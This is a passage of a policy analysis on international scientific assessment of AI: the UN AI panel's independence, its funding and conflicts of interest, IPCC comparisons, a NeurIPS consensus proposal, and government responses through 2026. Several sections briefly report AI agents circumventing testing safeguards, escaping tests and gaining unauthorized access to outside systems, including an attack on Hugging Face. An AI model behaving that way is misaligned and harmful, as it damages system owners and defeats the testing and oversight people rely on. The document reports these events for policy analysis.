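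The ozone panels set a precedent by giving industry engineers a real role, but some companies sold substitutes for CFCs and had reason to say early that CFCs could be replaced. An AI developer's employee would more often be judging how dangerous the employer's own product is, with no rival product whose sales would benefit from a strict assessment.

The General Assembly requires candidates for the UN panel to declare their financial, professional and personal interests, rather than excluding people who have such interests. Members must keep their declarations up to date. The Assembly did not require anyone to publish them, and Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the first report. The European Medicines Agency has a public database of its experts' interests, the World Health Organization discloses them before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps them confidential.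 Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to be among the most open, so copying the IPCC would mean publishing less than they recommend. They also want a standing committee that can require members to withdraw from a subject.

The panel's funding raises the same question. The report lists its supporters as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. It gives no amounts or conditions, although the Assembly had asked donors to make their contributions public "in the interest of full transparency". Tucker and colleagues say none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They recommend pooled funding, so that nobody can link a particular government's money to a particular finding.

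Governments also tried to keep the panel independent of the UN. According to Oweke, UN agencies were competing for donors and for control of AI policy, and member states did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. They asked the Secretary-General to draw staff from across the UN. Tucker and colleagues report that the secretariat was nevertheless in that office by July 2026, and they want a firewall between the office's policy work and the panel's science.

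### Is the IPCC a model to avoid?

The objections so far come from people who want an international assessment of AI to succeed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, opposes the idea. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, written just after the Bletchley summit, relays complaints that the IPCC is too pessimistic, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill author teams with people who share their views. The institute also fears that companies could end up needing an AI panel's approval before they may sell their models.

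Climate scientists have underestimated some important changes more often than they have overestimated them, so the record doesn't support the charge of pessimism. Politics can have some influence on who writes the IPCC's reports, because its Bureau chooses authors from a list that governments help to draw up. The UN panel is arguably more exposed to stacking, because the Assembly appoints its members directly, but the open call and the limit of two people per nationality make it hard for one government to dominate.

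The fear of licensing rested on an agreement at Bletchley, separate from the scientific report, in which eight companies accepted government-supervised tests of their most advanced models before release. In 2026 neither the Safety Report's team nor the UN panel can approve or ban anything. Their findings might one day support a licensing law, but a parliament would still have to pass it.

The complaint about conformity deserves more attention, and critics with very different politics share part of it. Bommasani, who admires the IPCC, concedes that authors who seek consensus tend to concentrate on expected outcomes they can quantify, and may play down extreme ones. Experts on AI disagree most about extreme outcomes, so a close copy of the IPCC's method would work worst on the question that worries people most. Tucker and colleagues say the UN panel smoothed over its members' differences and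 noted only that no member endorses every point. They want it to set out competing views and the basis for each. Morse and colleagues proposed a norm that the yearly report include "all credible positions".

Reporting the range of credible positions would depart from the IPCC's approach, probably for the better, but someone would have to decide which positions are credible. If the standard is low, a company could get its doubts into the report, as tobacco and oil companies got theirs into newspapers. An author team can limit that by requiring evidence for each position and stating how many of its members hold it.

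### Leaving it to a scientific conference

Bommasani argues that AI policy needs three kinds of work: producing evidence, bringing it together, and finding out what scientists agree on. He thinks the Safety Report is the best existing effort at the second and should be limited to that. For the third he proposes NeurIPS, the best-known AI research conference, which drew over 16,000 people in person in 2024.

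He prefers it to the AI summits because politicians dominate those, and their positions can change quickly. In 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, spoke at the British summit about the full range of AI risks. In 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Researchers run NeurIPS, and he thinks policymakers would trust a consensus that researchers had reached by a fair process.

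He proposes small steps for NeurIPS: a working group that meets all year, a call for papers aimed at settling disagreements, and debates with surveys of the audience before and after. He wants to start with technical questions that block policy. One is which tests of AI models are reliable. The EU's AI Act requires developers to use tests that reflect "the state of the art", but nobody has agreed on what that is. Another is how to decide which models a law should cover. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others think computing power is a poor guide to danger, and others would accept it combined with other measures.

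Many researchers would say that policy isn't NeurIPS's business. Bommasani replies that peer review already shapes what the field regards as true, and that the conference has widened its scope many times. To the objection that AI researchers disagree too much, he answers that climate scientists also disagreed strongly, and that opponents can still agree on how to measure something. Casper, Kapoor and Narayanan differ over when to regulate AI but all want more evidence from companies, which suggests that he is right about this last point.

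A harder problem is that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and many of its attendees and leaders work there. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest, but those usually concern one paper, whereas an agreed threshold could decide which companies have to obey a law. Another problem is that governments would have no part in the process, so they would feel even less ownership of the result than they do of the UN panel's report. Economists, lawyers and doctors, whose knowledge the UN panel was designed to include, would be a small minority.

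Bommasani, writing before the UN panel had started work, warned that several groups seeking consensus at once could divide the field. Pouget and colleagues expected two reports to strengthen each other if their teams coordinated. These views conflict less if the groups do different jobs. NeurIPS could settle which tests to trust, and the two assessments could then use the results, much as the IPCC draws on research it didn't commission. Bommasani designed the pilots to be cheap, so the conference can drop the idea without losing much if researchers can't agree even on how to test a model.

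## What have governments done with the shared findings on AI?

Governments have had an international assessment of AI since May 2024, when Yoshua Bengio's team published the interim version of the International AI Safety Report. Since then they have signed several declarations, and some have begun to discuss an international agency. The assessments may have prompted these steps, but so may accidents with AI systems or hopes of getting ahead of rivals. The order of events and the reasons leaders gave help distinguish these possible causes.

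### Four summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They had no assessment to rely on, since the summit was only then commissioning one, and no major accident had happened. But they had seen from ChatGPT what AI systems could do, and experts had alarmed them. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists had played a similar part in climate policy at Villach in 1985, before the IPCC existed.

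At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU acknowledged the interim report in their statement. The report recommended no policies, but the ministers went further. They named severe risks, such as models that help people make biological weapons or that evade human oversight, and promised to work on thresholds for such risks before the next summit. Sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement.

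The first full edition came out in January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement there that did not mention the report or take up the thresholds. Perlo calls the statement "watery" and describes a summit spread over many subjects, including AI's use of energy and water and its weakness in less common languages. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity and did not adequately address national security. President Macron also used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

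Perlo had urged governments to use the next summit to start work on binding agreements. In New Delhi in February 2026, about 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, instead endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary cooperation and stressed spreading AI's benefits. Bengio's team had published the second edition of its report two weeks earlier. Governments had much more evidence in Paris and New Delhi than at Bletchley, yet promised less about safety. A new American administration and competition for investment explain the change better than anything in the reports.

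### A vote in New York and a dialogue in Geneva

The General Assembly created the UN AI Panel in August 2025 without a vote. When it appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

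The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and spoke of technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026), the United States, as the world leader in AI, refused to cede authority to bodies that "authoritarian regimes" might influence. It also objected to the "non-transparent way" the panel was chosen. Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates.

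None of these objections was about evidence, and the panel had not yet published any findings to dispute. The order a month earlier withdrawing the United States from the IPCC didn't challenge the science either.

The 117 countries had different reasons for voting yes. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, wanted them to have a fair part in shaping the rules. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building, or helping countries develop their own AI skills, as a "core issue". Britain and the EU stressed the panel's independence. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained over its Russian member, whom it accused of managing a state-owned bank. The vote to appoint the experts is therefore weak evidence that governments will accept their findings.

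Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, five days after the panel's first report came out. Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, and participants praised collaboration based on science, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. IISD's account includes no government commitments. An assessment is most likely to influence people who have a decision to make, and the delegates had met to exchange views.

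### The break-ins and the calls for an agency

In the summer of 2026, governments learned that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, in several cases while companies were testing them.

On 21 September, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatures came from 20 countries and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed, though many newspapers reported 22 countries. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds.

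The signatories gave two reasons for acting. AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and leading scientists and executives were warning that development might outpace control. The signatories did not name the Safety Report or the UN panel. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre told Norwegian media he was responding to concerns from people in AI companies. The organisers also pointed to the attack on Hugging Face to explain their urgency, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian report that relays Politico.

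Both leaders had the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind as a model. Stubb preferred a body inside the UN but told Politico he would keep other options open, so that nobody would reject the body just because it was part of the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take up the idea. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch. The call is not binding and does not define the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

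Two days later France convened the UN Security Council to hear from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio. Amodei called for common testing standards, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Council that the race between companies "is not a law of nature", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. The panel's work thus reached the Council mainly through him.

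The American speaker, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express. Guterres had said almost the same thing in July to argue for the UN panel. Kratsios used it to argue that governments should build up their own expertise and share good practice, without a "global regulatory scheme". People can therefore agree that understanding must come before governing and still disagree about who should develop that understanding.

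The Council's mandate is peace and security, so it heard about only some of the panel's subjects. In an IPS Journal essay, a former OECD official complains that the briefing ignored effects on jobs, inequality and young people's mental health, and that Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, should have been invited. The official supports the Finnish and Norwegian proposal but sees a practical obstacle. International bodies such as the Basel Committee, which coordinates banking supervision, work because each country sends officials with roughly the same job. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries can't investigate companies or punish them.

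Macron gathered governments and companies again on 9 November. Nine governments, this time including Britain and France, and nine companies signed the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models and a public store of non-sensitive test results. Developers also promised to build in ways of shutting their models down. The groundwork the signatories listed for their agreement includes the Finnish and Norwegian call, the Security Council meeting and earlier political commitments, but neither scientific assessment.

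The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and it sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Stanciuc counted only six governments among the signatories, so the list may have grown after the meeting.

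The idea of an international body became weaker between September and November, as the table shows.

| 2026 | Who agreed or asked | What they wanted between countries |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Explore an institution for standards and verification |
| September | Six American companies, at the White House | Nothing international; voluntary safety measures at home |
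| October | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | A body with containment standards and a registry of security incidents |
| 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies, in Paris | Common tests; explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| September to November | The United States and China | A dialogue and a direct channel for serious incidents |

### What the United States and China agreed

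President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He added that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Two days later he received Xi Jinping in Washington. The White House then announced that a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

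Bessent described the purpose of the US-China channel in a speech on 10 November. The two governments would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, alert each other to serious incidents and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It might keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and neither has to slow its AI development to use it.

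Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a less specific account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

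On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. The two countries also still disagreed about American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and their leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

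Strategic interest explains most of this. The most concrete topic the two leading AI powers discussed in Shenzhen was military use. The General Assembly had kept that out of the UN panel's mandate, so the panel can have contributed little to the discussion. The break-ins probably had more to do with the incident channel, but Washington and Beijing chose to handle them between themselves.

### Was this AI's ozone hole?

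Unlike the reports, the break-ins seem to have given governments actual events to discuss. When the Security Council debated AI in September 2025, speakers called it a "double-edged sword" (United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*). A year later, the speakers included the head of a company that AI agents had attacked. On the same day, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read files that were not public. He had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call two days earlier.

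The timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused the response. Company leaders were calling for restraint in the same weeks, and Støre gave their concerns as his reason. The ozone case shows how dates can mislead, since the Montreal negotiators deliberately disregarded the Antarctic hole.

Reports may still have prepared governments to understand the attack on Hugging Face. Because chemists had already warned about chlorine, it was one of the first explanations scientists considered for the ozone hole. In AI, the ministers in Seoul had listed evasion of human oversight among the severe risks in 2024, and on 1 July 2026, shortly before the attack, the UN panel described agents violating instructions. Without that background, officials might have treated the attack as ordinary hacking. The leaders who signed in September also used terms such as "capability thresholds" and "independent evaluation",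 which had been common in AI safety debates since at least the Seoul summit. Their wording is the best sign that the assessments had an influence, but it is indirect evidence, since companies and campaigners use the same terms.

The comparison with the ozone hole fails in several ways. The hole came back every spring, and any country with the right instruments could measure it, but the public knows about the AI incidents mainly because companies disclosed them or let investigators in. Better incident reporting, which the Paris signatories promised, would make the evidence on AI more like the ozone record.

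Once researchers had traced the ozone hole to chlorine, governments also knew what to do, because the chlorine came from a small group of products. A government that knows an AI agent escaped from a test still doesn't know which models to restrict. Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim, told the Security Council, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI." He added that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than American ones. People can therefore cite the attack to argue for either tighter or looser safeguards.

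The largest difference between the CFC and AI cases is in what the leading country stood to gain from limits. The United States would have benefited from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, but the Trump administration sees limits on AI as a threat to the US lead. The incidents did move the administration as far as an alert channel with China, which is consistent with protecting that lead.

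### Can the UN panel matter without the United States?

The first argument against the panel is that it would struggle to get evidence. It can't compel American companies to share anything, and the US government, which calls the panel an overreach, is unlikely to do so on its behalf. Other UN members also couldn't do much to limit the training of frontier models without the United States. Better reports wouldn't change the US government's position, because it objects to the UN's authority, not to the panel's findings.

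The panel can still help governments decide how to use AI, even if the leading AI power ignores it. Guterres said it would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technical ability. A ministry in Nairobi or Montevideo that can't test a model itself may still have to decide whether schools and hospitals should use it. Its government can't control how companies train AI, but it can refuse to buy a product or demand proof that it works in a local language. The EU can do more, because American companies must follow its rules if they want to sell there.

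The history of climate cooperation offers some support for this. While American presidents were rejecting climate agreements, courts relied on the IPCC and American scientists kept writing its reports. Two American professors sit on the UN's AI panel even though their government voted against it. American policy has also changed with the president, so a later administration might want advice from a panel that already exists. But the IPCC depends less on American evidence than an AI panel does, because researchers in any country can measure the climate.

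American evidence could still reach the panel through the companies. Guterres has welcomed the panel's first short, single-topic brief and invited outside experts to contribute, including people at frontier laboratories, according to Sada El-Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised in Paris to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, although the US government did not sign. Nobody can enforce that promise, but if the companies keep it, the panel will have more evidence to assess than its political support would suggest.
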